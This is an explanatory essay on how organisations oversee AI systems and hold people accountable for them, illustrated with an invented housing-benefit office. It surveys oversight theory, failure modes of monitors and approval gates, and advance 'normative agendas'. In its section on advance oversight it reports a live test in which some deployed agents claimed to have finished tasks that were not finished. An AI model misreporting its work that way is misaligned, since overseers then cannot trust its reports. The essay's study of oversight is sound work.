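# Oversight of interactions between people and AI systems: institutional designs and how they fail

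## Who interacts, who oversees and what oversight is

Oversight of an AI system means watching the system's conduct with the knowledge and power to correct or stop it. The overseer is the person, team or body that an organisation assigns to this work. Hospitals, banks and public offices use AI systems to read scans, answer customers and assess claims, and they often try to do so safely by having someone there to catch mistakes. In their framework *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe that people often propose human oversight as a safeguard but typically don't specify what it should consist of. They warn that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it.

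### The parties

In an invented example, people on low incomes apply to a housing-benefit office for help with their rent. The office runs an AI agent, which is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, often many in a row, to reach a goal someone gave it. The agent answers applicants' questions, asks for missing documents, looks up income records and drafts a decision. Some applicants deal with the agent themselves, while others use their own AI assistant to fill in the form and exchange messages with it. Approvals go out automatically, but a caseworker must sign every refusal. An outside company supplies the model the agent runs on, and an ombudsman, an official independent of the office, hears complaints.

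The applicant who chats with the agent is its user. She is also an affected person, meaning someone for whom the system's output or actions have consequences, whether or not they use it. The office is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The company is a provider, an organisation that develops and supplies an AI system or model. The caseworker is an overseer. Her team leader and the technical staff who monitor the agent's performance are also overseers, but at a greater distance, and they need not communicate with applicants.

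The terms "provider" and "deployer" come from the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, which leaves some cases unclear. Article 3, in the European Commission's online edition, defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. The applicant with her own assistant is therefore not a deployer. Chatting with the office's agent probably does not make her one either. In a parallel case discussed by CDBF, a banking-law centre in Geneva, a bank's customer can put questions to its chatbot, but the bank controls how the chatbot responds and is the likely deployer. The definition of a provider also covers an organisation that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name, so a benefit office that commissioned its agent from a contractor could be both provider and deployer.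 Article 3 does not define affected persons and mentions them only in its definition of AI literacy. RTR, the Austrian regulator, notes that neither users nor affected persons are "actors" in the Act's sense.

### Four relations that need oversight

The simplest relation is between a person and an AI system. Suppose the agent wrongly tells an applicant that students cannot claim, and she gives up. The office never refuses her, so no caseworker has anything to sign, and checking only refusals will miss her case.

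AI systems also interact with each other. Each agent acts for a principal, and the office's agent and the applicant's assistant have different principals. A whole application can pass between them without anyone reading any of it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how groups of agents fail when one does not share or request necessary information. That paper considers agents working together on one task, whereas the two agents in the benefit office case serve separate interests. The office's logs contain the agents' messages but not what the applicant told her assistant. Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents.

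An AI system may also deal with people who never agreed to deal with it. For example, the agent writes to a landlord to confirm the rent, or looks up the earnings of a lodger whose income counts towards the household's. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people may not know that an automated system is making decisions about them. If the lodger doesn't know about the agent, she can't complain that it got her wages wrong.

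Overseers also have to deal with one another. The caseworker assumes that the technical staff have tested how the agent calculates income, while the technical staff assume that a caseworker would notice if the figures were wrong. Gaube and colleagues found a similar risk when they applied their framework to hiring. Writing down who did what showed them that responsibility might be diffused between two formally designated overseers. Lawmakers have sometimes required a second overseer all the same. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, a deployer may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. Separate verification matters because a second person who relies on the first person's check adds very little.

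### What counts as oversight

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system's operation and output, and intervene when its risks call for it. "Deliberate" means that somebody has assigned the job and trained the person who does it. By this definition, a clerk who happens to notice an odd letter on the printer is not overseeing the system, although she is useful.

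*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the roles that people play while an AI system runs, has a stricter definition. A person counts as an overseer only if she is systematically prepared to monitor the process and is in a position to step in, so as to reduce the risks substantially. By that standard, a caseworker with no time to read the file is not an overseer, whatever her job description. Organisations will still call her one, though, and it seems more useful to have a name for nominal oversight than to exclude it from the definition.

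Operating a system differs from overseeing it. Gaube and colleagues separate a task layer, where people use the AI system to get a job done, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that job and step in. These are roles, and one person can fill both. Their example is a radiologist who reads scans with an AI tool, overrides its errors and reports the pattern of errors to others. The caseworker operates the agent when she has it draft a letter, and oversees it when she checks the draft against the payslips and can reject it. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same overlap among people who use AI agents for their own purposes, because the agent keeps asking its user to approve the next step. In this sense, the applicant is overseeing her assistant, without any training in how to do so, when she taps "allow" to let it send off her bank statements.

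Accountability comes after oversight. It means explaining one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences (an accountability forum). This becomes difficult when many people and organisations contributed to the harm (the problem of many hands). An overseer could intervene while a letter refusing a tenant's claim is still a draft. By the time the ombudsman asks why the office refused the claim in March, the tenant may have moved out.

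### Before, during and after an action

Oversight can also happen at other times. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) separates design time, run time and inspection time. In the benefit office, a team tests the agent on old claims before launch and decides what it may do (design time), the caseworker reads each refusal before it is sent (run time), and a reviewer goes through last month's approvals (inspection time).

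The EDPS considers oversight during operation potentially the most consequential, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect, but it is expensive because someone has to be present for every case. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study, predicts that delayed review will become more common as AI agents act more on their own, because it can cover more activity. Whether the delay is tolerable depends on what the office can correct afterwards. For example, paying arrears on a wrongly refused claim does not give a tenant back the flat she lost while waiting.

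Delayed review can also reveal patterns that no single file shows. A caseworker may read forty refusals and find each of them reasonable, but be unable to tell that the agent turns down self-employed applicants twice as often as everyone else. An analyst with a year of decisions can find this quickly. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight. The analyst can then have the system retrained or redesigned, whereas the caseworker can only correct individual cases.

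Writers on oversight also describe where a person stands in relation to the system's decisions. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) lists the usual terms. Someone *in the loop* is an active part of the system's operating cycle, as the caseworker is when a refusal needs her signature. Someone *on the loop* supervises and intervenes only when necessary, like a team leader who watches the automatic approvals and can halt them. Someone *in command* determines what the system does at a high level, like the benefit office's director, who decides whether the agent should draft refusals at all.

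The most common phrase is "human in the loop", which Mitchell and colleagues trace to several fields with different ideas of what the human is for. In aviation the person prevents harm, in autonomous weapons the person authorises the consequential act, and in machine learning people's responses help to train the system. An office that reports having a human in the loop could mean any of these. Having a human in the loop also doesn't guarantee oversight. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* treats oversight as a kind of on-the-loop role, because an overseer exists to correct a process that could run without her, and a person who just rubber-stamps the output provides no meaningful oversight. The caseworker is in the loop because she signs the decision, but she is an overseer only if she is ready and able to withhold her signature.

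### Nominal and effective oversight

Much of what goes wrong here starts with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it deserves. Say the agent drafts a refusal because an applicant earned £2,100 last month. The caseworker opens the payslip, sees £2,100 and signs. A third of it was holiday pay that the employer will not pay again, and she might well have spotted that if she had worked out the income herself. Article 14 requires providers to supply high-risk systems so that overseers can remain aware of this tendency, which is a weaker requirement than that they resist it. EDPS goes further and says that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, EDPS wants the deployer to treat the system as if it were running on its own.

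Nominal oversight is oversight that an organisation has assigned and recorded but that has little chance of changing an outcome. Suppose the caseworker has ninety refusals to review a day, with five minutes for each, and sees the agent's summary instead of the documents. Her manager asks for written reasons only when she disagrees with the agent. She will sign every refusal but change hardly any. According to the EDPS, something similar happened in Poland, where the public employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers had the authority to override the algorithm, but they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

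Oversight is effective when it detects and corrects enough errors to lower the risk the organisation set it up to address. In a better-run office, the same caseworker has fewer files and sees the payslips first. She notices the holiday pay, overrides the refusal and tells the technical staff, who fix the calculation. The next month, fewer tenants are wrongly refused. That drop shows the oversight is effective. The override alone would not show this, because overseers also make mistakes, and a long list of overrides may include many wrong ones.

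The difference between these two offices could arise even if their staff were equally diligent. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* adopts four requirements for an effective overseer from Sterz and colleagues (2024): the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (which exhaustion can take away) and the motivation to do the job properly. The caseworker with ninety files may be as motivated as anyone, but she lacks the knowledge because the office has kept the documents from her, and by mid-afternoon she probably lacks the concentration as well.

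"Effective" oversight can also be more or less ambitious. In Gaube and colleagues' scheme, the least ambitious form is for a person to take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Finding errors that the system has not flagged is harder. The hardest is correcting bad outputs and leaving good ones alone so reliably that the person and system together do better than either would alone. Even the first needs deliberate design. For example, when income records contradict what an applicant declared, the agent should pass the case to a person, which is called escalation. EDPS cautions that a system may register high uncertainty and carry on regardless unless its designers gave it an explicit mechanism for handing over.

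### Bainbridge's argument

People have suspected for more than forty years that automation makes its own supervision harder. In *Ironies of Automation*, which is about industrial plants and includes some examples from aircraft cockpits, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who think of the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator's remaining job is to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

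Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. The operator also has to take over when something is already wrong with the process, so she must be better than usual at a job she has hardly practised. Monitoring is hard too, because in experiments Bainbridge cited, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention beyond about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the plant installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, she also has no obvious standard by which to judge those decisions, and Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

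Others have since made the same point about newer machines. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) includes Endsley's "automation conundrum", in which overseers become less likely to notice critical information and to take control when needed as automation becomes more extensive and more reliable. Mitchell and colleagues extend it to AI agents, though they describe the evidence as emerging.

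Not all of this applies to a benefit office. Caseworkers have a steady supply of files to read, unlike plant operators watching a panel where nothing changes, and a housing claim can usually wait until tomorrow. Bainbridge herself thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed. But the problem of lost practice applies almost fully. Caseworkers who spent years calculating entitlements by hand can sense when a figure is wrong, and their successors will never have done those calculations. Bainbridge reported the same worry about plants monitored by former manual operators. One of her suggestions was to let operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. A benefit office could do something similar by having caseworkers decide some claims before they see the agent's draft.

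### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Legal documents and compliance audits can establish what an organisation must do and whether it has done so on paper, but they are less able to show whether the oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the lack of clear standards for effective oversight as an unsolved problem and predicts that testing for compliance will be complex.

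Controlled experiments are better suited to questions of cause. A researcher can plant the same errors in the files of two groups of reviewers, give one group more time or a different screen, and count what each group catches. But a volunteer on a single afternoon is a poor substitute for a caseworker in her third year, so studying experienced staff requires observing working organisations. Observers can find out what staff do when the written procedure gets in their way, but they can seldom count the errors that everybody missed.

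Official inquiries explain why a particular failure went uncorrected for so long. Many can demand internal documents and question the people who ignored the warnings. Because they begin with a failure, they don't show how often similar arrangements work. Recent cases at AI developers provide evidence on whether a board, an auditor or an outside evaluator can change what a company does with its newest systems before the decision is final, but much of what outsiders know about those cases comes from the companies themselves.

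## What accountability theory says an overseer needs

People who oversee an AI system usually answer to someone else for how well they do it. In the housing-benefit office, the caseworker answers to her team leader, the team leader to the director, and the office to the ombudsman. Political scientists have long studied these relationships and why they fail. More recently, philosophers and psychologists have asked what an overseer needs to prevent harm.

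### Accountability as a relationship

"Accountability" often means little more than good conduct, a meaning so broad that it is hard to check whether anyone is accountable. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) proposed a narrower definition for the study of European government. Under this definition, a person or organisation (the actor) is accountable when it must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, and when it may face consequences. The forum might be a manager, a court, a parliament or, for the benefit office, the ombudsman.

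If any of these steps is missing, the result is weaker than accountability. If the ombudsman asks about a refusal in March and gets only the refusal letter, she can still question the director and pass judgement, but she may never learn that the agent counted holiday pay as regular income. If the office publishes its monthly refusal rates but takes no questions, it is transparent but not accountable. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition for accountability and not a substitute for it, because publication doesn't oblige any particular forum to examine the figures. If the ombudsman reads the whole file and finds against the office, but her finding can have no consequences, the office has only given her information.

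For Bovens, accountability depends on the possibility of consequences, whether or not anyone imposes them. The consequences can be informal, and they can come from someone other than the forum. Ombudsmen in many countries have no power to punish but can be very effective at getting redress, and audit offices rely on parliaments to put pressure on ministers.

A forum judges conduct after the event, but people who expect awkward questions often change what they do beforehand. A director who knows that the ombudsman will ask how long caseworkers spend on each refusal has a reason to give them more than five minutes. The AI agent can generate an explanation for a refusal, but a reprimand or a fine would mean nothing to it, so a person or the organisation has to answer for the agent's actions.

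An office can also have too many forums, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The ombudsman asks whether the office treated a tenant fairly, while an auditor asks what each decision cost. The ombudsman may fault a director who cuts review time to please the auditor.

### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Forums often can't tell whom to question. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. Bovens adds that staff come and go, so an organisation's conduct often results from "the interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Staff follow rules they take to be traditional, and they leave before anyone finds out that their own ideas didn't work.

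In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing, where teams write software in pieces and companies build products from components that other companies wrote. She argued that accountability is also harder because people treat bugs as inevitable and blame the computer, and because software firms claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

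Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that AI agents make this worse by widening the existing gaps between what the model's provider, the provider of the finished system and the deployer each know. They also argue that legal duties on providers to disclose information don't adequately deal with responsibility split in this way. In the benefit office, the company that trained the model has never seen a housing claim. The contractor who built the agent knows how it calculates income, and the office knows which tenants complain. It might take all three to work out why holiday pay keeps causing refusals.

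Bovens describes four ways a forum can respond to the problem of many hands. It can hold the organisation itself to account, without sorting out who did what. It can hold the person at the top to account and leave her to deal with her subordinates. It can hold any member responsible for the conduct of the whole, which Bovens thinks appropriate only in special circumstances, such as small collegiate bodies. Or it can judge individuals by what each of them contributed, which he considers by far the most adequate morally. This last approach takes a lot of work, though, and a forum short of time may instead hold to account the person whose name is on the decision.

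In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, Elish argued, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Commentators often give the example of the safety driver in the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona. The caseworker with ninety refusals a day is another obvious candidate. Her signature is on every letter, but other people chose the summary screen, the workload and the rule that she must give reasons only when she disagrees, so a forum that judged her by her actual contribution would soon have to question her manager too.

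### Procedures that drift away from the work

Organisations can also satisfy a forum without changing the work it is asking about. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not the procedures help. When a procedure gets in the way of the job, the organisation often keeps it on paper and lets staff work differently, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers then avoid looking too closely and trust that everyone is acting in good faith. This can happen without anyone planning to deceive. For example, a benefit office might have a manual that tells caseworkers to open every payslip and a daily target that makes this impossible.

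An audit ought to expose this, but it may not. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors increasingly check an organisation's systems of control and seldom check the work itself. An auditor at the benefit office could confirm that a review policy exists, that every refusal has a signature and that the log is complete, even while tenants lose their homes because of arithmetic errors. Power also saw the opposite danger, where the audit comes to dominate the work and staff put their effort into whatever leaves a record. A caseworker who must write a note on every file may concentrate on the notes and stop phoning applicants.

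*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar risk for AI agents. An organisation can document the limits it sets for an agent and inspect the agent's logs on schedule, but this can still become "oversight theatre" that satisfies a regulator's checklist without changing what the system does.

### Delegating to people and to AI agents

Economists describe delegation as a principal-agent problem. A principal gives a task to an agent who knows more than she does about how the work is going and may want something different. The principal can specify which actions she permits, require reports, set constraints that make deviations easier to detect, and reward the results she wants.

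This describes the caseworker's position well. The office is her principal, and it can't easily see how carefully she works, because her signature looks the same whether or not she opened the payslips. If the office counts files per day, she will process many files. When the office hires an overseer to watch the AI agent, it therefore has a second delegation to supervise.

The theory fits the AI agent less well. Baum and colleagues keep the economists' description of delegation but drop the assumption that the agent has its own interests, which the principal must align through incentives. They are concerned instead with misalignment and drift, where the system has inherited or developed dispositions that differ from what the principal laid down, and a bonus won't correct these. The office also can't rely on an AI agent picking up unwritten knowledge the way human staff do. A new caseworker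 learns from colleagues that December payslips often include one-off payments, and her manager can ask whether she sees why that matters. An AI agent has had no such training on the job, and there is no guarantee that talking to it will change how it behaves afterwards. The office therefore has to write down much that it could leave unsaid to a person.

An agent can lose money without any wish to do so, because the people it deals with have their own interests and can take advantage of it. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. Anthropic later tried again with better models and tools and a second AI agent as "CEO", and results in its own offices improved substantially. At the headquarters of the *Wall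 Street Journal*, however, where customers also wanted bargains, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console.

When the other party also sends an agent, the result can be bad even if each agent serves its own principal faithfully. The applicant's assistant might leave out a lodger's earnings because nobody asked, and the office's agent might accept the form because nothing looked wrong. Neither principal has authority over the other's agent. Baum and colleagues leave such cases outside their account because they think their analysis of responsibility is hard to extend to several principals. Bovens's model offers some help, since a forum can judge people who never worked for it, as courts do. An ombudsman or court with the right to see both sets of logs could reconstruct what happened between the two agents, though only after the event.

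### Four conditions for an effective overseer

A forum can give an overseer a reason to try, but she may still fail. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They hold that an overseer is effective, meaning she can reliably reduce risk, if and only if she meets all four requirements mentioned earlier, which they call causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

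Causal power means the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The overseer of a factory robot might need a stop button. For a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough to be able to disregard a ranking and report the problem to the provider. Sterz and colleagues warn against pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace where the overseer's decisions are ignored by default. The override button on the caseworker's screen is a pseudo-option if the team leader routinely reverses her overrides.

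Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what would happen if she did. She can be unsure or even ignorant about some of this, as long as she knows enough to reduce the risk.

Self-control means that the overseer can decide on any course of action open to her and follow it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Fitting intentions means that she wants to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Such a person could have all the power, knowledge and self-control the job requires, but would still make the outcomes worse.

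On their account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so an effective overseer is someone who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. This helps to explain what is wrong with a moral crumple zone. If the caseworker lacked both the knowledge and the power to prevent a wrongful refusal, she was not an effective overseer, and for the same reason she was not responsible for the refusal.

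Some features of a workplace affect several conditions at once. Time pressure limits what an overseer can find out, and if she has only a split second to override the system, she also loses the power to do so. After a long run without errors, she may develop what psychologists call learned carelessness. A recruiter may have to both invite the best candidates and correct unfair rankings, and these two jobs can conflict.

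Making an overseer more accountable doesn't always make her more effective. Sterz and colleagues expect that someone who has to explain her conduct may pay closer attention. But if she must file a report whenever she overrides the system, she may let doubtful outputs pass because she isn't sure she could defend the override. An office that wants her to be both accountable and effective should probably also ask her to justify some of her decisions to accept the system's output.

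### Meaningful human control

A related idea, "meaningful human control", comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many states and campaigners agreed that lethal force should remain under such control, but they had no detailed theory of what it was. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered a philosophical account, also meant for systems such as self-driving cars. They too hold that being in the loop is not enough, for example if a person's only task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on.

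Their account has two conditions. The *tracking* condition is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would change if either were different. They illustrate this with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was actually detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The benefit office's agent has a similar fault if it refuses everyone whose latest payslip is above a threshold. The office's reason for refusing applicants is that they can afford the rent. Most of the agent's refusals may be right, but it would also refuse an applicant who can't afford the rent and whose payslip is above the threshold only because of a one-off payment.

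The *tracing* condition is that people can trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. As Baum and colleagues restate it, this person must understand what the system can do and be in the right position to bear moral responsibility for it. The choice that makes someone responsible may come well before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely by the time she crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink when she knew she would drive. The responsible person may also be someone other than the operator. A pilot ought to check in advance whether the aircraft's collision-avoidance system will let her act as she should, but she has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of that. If the system prevents this through no fault of her own, responsibility may trace back to them.

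An arrangement can satisfy this account but not that of Sterz and colleagues, or the reverse, because this one is about a whole system of people and machines and theirs is about a person. A caseworker could meet all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions and still spend her days correcting an agent that tracks the wrong thing. An automatic approval process could track the office's reasons very well with nobody watching individual cases. The two accounts also treat bad purposes differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. An office that wanted to discourage claims and built an agent that did so could be fully in control of it. An overseer who willingly went along would presumably fail Sterz and colleagues' requirement of fitting intentions.

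### Oversight exercised in advance

When an AI agent takes dozens of small actions an hour, its overseer has few good moments to step in. Approving each action removes most of the benefit of having an agent, and reviewing patterns later may reveal harm only after it has happened. Baum and colleagues conclude that overseers must do much of their work before the agent acts.

Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence. It has a sensible reason for declining each meeting, such as a slot that is already taken. Over a week, though, most of the requests it declines come from students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The group leader would never have chosen this pattern, but she wouldn't have objected to any single refusal. Baum and colleagues call her commitment to her students a distal reason, one that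 bears on conduct over time more than on a single reply. Reviewing replies one by one won't protect that commitment, so she has to tell the agent about it beforehand.

She does this in what they call a normative agenda, which sets out the purposes of the delegation, the actions the agent may and may not take, the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand over to a person. A benefit office's agenda might say that the agent must never contact a landlord without the applicant's consent, and that it must escalate any claim where last month's pay differs by more than a fifth from the previous month's. The second rule would have brought the holiday pay to someone's attention. The office could also add approval gates, points where the agent must wait for a person's permission before acting. It could place one before any refusal to a family with children.

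The idea draws on earlier work on automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's job into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring is the weak point, as Bainbridge argued, so Baum and colleagues shift effort to the steps before and after it. They want the principal to revise the agenda each time she inspects what the agent did. They still want people to intervene while the agent is running, at times set by the agenda.

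Advance oversight can fail if the principal leaves something important out of the agenda, if the system doesn't represent the agenda properly or doesn't follow it, or if nobody reads the logs. Baum and colleagues cite a live test of deployed agents in which some reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise, so whoever inspects the logs can't rely on the agent's own reports. The agenda also takes time to write and maintain, and a manager with no time to review refusals may not have time for this either. Baum and colleagues think an organisation should put off using a high-risk agent if it can't get the agent to follow its agenda or can't check whether it does.

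### The chance of stopping a harmful action

A simple product combines these conditions. For an overseer to stop a harmful action, the system has to show it to her, she has to recognise it as harmful, she has to be both permitted and willing to act, and she has to act in time:

P(stopped) = P(shown) × P(recognised) × P(may and will act) × P(in time)

Each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. With invented values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is about 0.30, so about seven in ten harmful actions get through even though no step fails more than 40% of the time. Out of 100 such actions, the overseer sees 80, recognises 48 as harmful, tries to stop about 34 and succeeds with about 30.

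Improving the weakest factor can raise the result the most. Perfect recognition would raise it from 0.30 to 0.50, while perfect timing would raise it only to 0.34. An office whose caseworkers can't recognise errors would therefore gain little from buying a faster stop button.

The product also shows that a second reviewer may add little. If two caseworkers each had a 0.30 chance of stopping a harmful action and worked independently at every step, together they would stop about 51% of harmful actions. But if they use the same screen, neither sees the fifth of actions it leaves out. Their combined chance is about 49% even if they are independent in every other respect, and adding more reviewers could not raise it above 80%.

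Failures can be sorted by the factor that was too low.

| Factor | What goes wrong | Example in the benefit office | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | The action never reaches an overseer | The agent wrongly tells a student that she can't claim, so there is no refusal to review | Sampling conversations, escalation rules |
| Recognised | The overseer sees the action and thinks it is fine | The caseworker sees £2,100 and doesn't notice the holiday pay | Original documents, training, fewer files |
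| May and will act | The overseer lacks authority, a real option or a good enough reason to use it | Only disagreement requires a written explanation | Clear authority, reasons for some agreements too |
| In time | The correction comes after the harm | The office reverses the refusal once the tenant has moved out | Approval gates, a delay before letters go out |

Most of the theory fits into this scheme. Epistemic access affects the first two factors, and self-control affects recognition because a tired person overlooks things. Fitting intentions affect the third factor, and causal power affects the third and fourth. Many hands can lower the third when each overseer expects another to act. Decoupling means that all four factors look high in the organisation's records when they are actually low.

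Limits set in advance work partly outside the product, because they reduce the number of harmful actions an agent attempts. If the overseer stops 30% of harmful actions, cutting the number attempted from 100 to 50 reduces the number that get through from about 70 to about 35. Rules on escalation also raise the first factor.

The product counts all harms equally, although wrongly evicting a family is much worse than sending a letter twice. It also ignores false alarms. A caseworker who overturned every refusal would score almost perfectly, and the office would pay many people who weren't entitled to the money. An office that measures the factors separately can't just multiply them, because caseworkers who recognise 60% of errors in a training exercise may do worse on real files, where the agent's summary can hide the detail they need.

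### How well the theory holds up

These conditions rest on argument more than measurement. Sterz and colleagues describe their work as conceptual and say that considerable research is needed to establish which conditions some workplace factors affect. They also deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague, because a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different amounts of knowledge and power. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since whenever an overseer misses an error, someone can say that her knowledge must have been insufficient. A fair test would measure the conditions first, then place known errors among real cases and count how many each overseer catches.

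*Don't blame me* (2026) provides some experimental support for the link between control, knowledge and responsibility. Participants oversaw a task that ended in a drone crash. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. These findings concern how overseers perceive their role, so they don't show whether people with a meaningful choice prevent more crashes.

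The requirement that an overseer have fitting intentions is perhaps the easiest condition to doubt. A caseworker who cares nothing about tenants might still check every payslip because she is afraid of losing her job. Sterz and colleagues could reply that her intentions fit the role, since she intends to catch errors. But then the condition requires little more than an intention to do the work, which an employer could secure with ordinary supervision. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, though it concedes that designers may be unable to stop someone with bad ones.

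A critic might also say that preventing errors isn't the only reason to have an overseer. A tenant may find a refusal easier to accept when a named person has signed it, and a court may want someone to question. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations gain legitimacy and resources from procedures that do little to improve their work, so even nominal review might help a benefit office keep the public's confidence. Sterz and colleagues accept that one could define effective oversight by other goals, including accountability and liability.

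The argument from legitimacy seems weak when it depends on a false belief. The tenant trusts the signature because she thinks somebody read her file. If nobody did, she has been misled, and she may also decide not to appeal, which removes one of the few remaining ways to find any error. It would be more honest to give her a named contact who doesn't claim to have reviewed the decision but has to answer her questions about it.

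Liability is a better reason for naming someone, but the caseworker is a poor choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people legally responsible for something they couldn't control may be unfair and difficult to enforce in court. Baum and colleagues would start with the principal, who they argue owes an explanation for any harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the chance to take precautions. Several parties can each owe a full explanation, so the ombudsman could demand answers from both the benefit office's director and the company that supplied the agent, and neither could avoid answering by pointing to the caseworker's signature.

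## The oversight arrangements an organisation can build

An organisation can place a check at almost any point in an AI system's work. In the benefit office, someone could decide beforehand what the agent may do, read its drafts, watch it run, review old files or hear complaints. The table shows how ten arrangements might look there.

| Arrangement | What it covers | When it acts | Information available | What it can stop | Who answers to whom | Typical failure |
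|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | One action by the agent | Before the action | The agent's request and the file | That action | Caseworker to team leader | The caseworker approves out of habit |
| Standing permission rules | Every action the agent attempts | At the attempt, with nobody present | Only what the rule mentions, such as an amount | Anything outside the limits | Manager who wrote the rules to director | The rules allow a harmful action |
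| Automated reviewer | The agent's drafts and messages | Before they go out | Text, documents and logs | A case, until a person looks at it | Technical lead to director | It shares the agent's mistakes or escalates too much |
| Live monitoring | The system as a whole | While it runs | Alerts and running totals | All of the agent's work | Technical staff to head of operations | Staff notice late or have no authority to pause the agent |
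| Second independent reader | A high-stakes decision | Before it takes effect | The same file, without the first verdict | That decision | Second caseworker to team leader | The second reader relies on the first |
| Audit of a sample | Past decisions, including agreements | Weeks later | Full files and logs | Repeats of the same error | Reviewer to internal oversight team | The sample contains only overrides |
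| Appeal route | Whatever an affected person disputes | After a complaint | The file and the person's own account | That decision, if the office can still reverse it | Appeals officer to ombudsman | Few people know about it |
| Internal oversight team | The agent, its overseers and the other checks | Continuously | All of the above, plus test results | Some or all of the agent's work | Team to director and board committee | It depends on the managers it checks |
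| Board committee | The director and the office's use of AI | Quarterly and before major changes | Reports from staff | The whole deployment | Committee to full board | It hears only what managers choose to report |
| Outside auditor | The office's controls and its claims about them | Yearly | Whatever the contract or the law opens up | Usually nothing directly | Auditor to board, regulator or public | It checks documents and never looks at decisions |

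### Checks before an action takes effect

An organisation that uses approval gates must first choose which actions to hold for approval. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests gates before high-stakes actions, before irreversible ones such as payments, and whenever an agent does something unusual. Users can add their own gates, for example on purchases above a certain amount.

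IMDA also wants approval requests to be short and clear, because people struggle with long logs. But the caseworker missed the holiday pay because the request was short. One solution is to show her the payslips before the agent's summary. For complicated tasks, IMDA suggests letting the person edit the agent's plan, since being able only to approve or reject it may not be enough.

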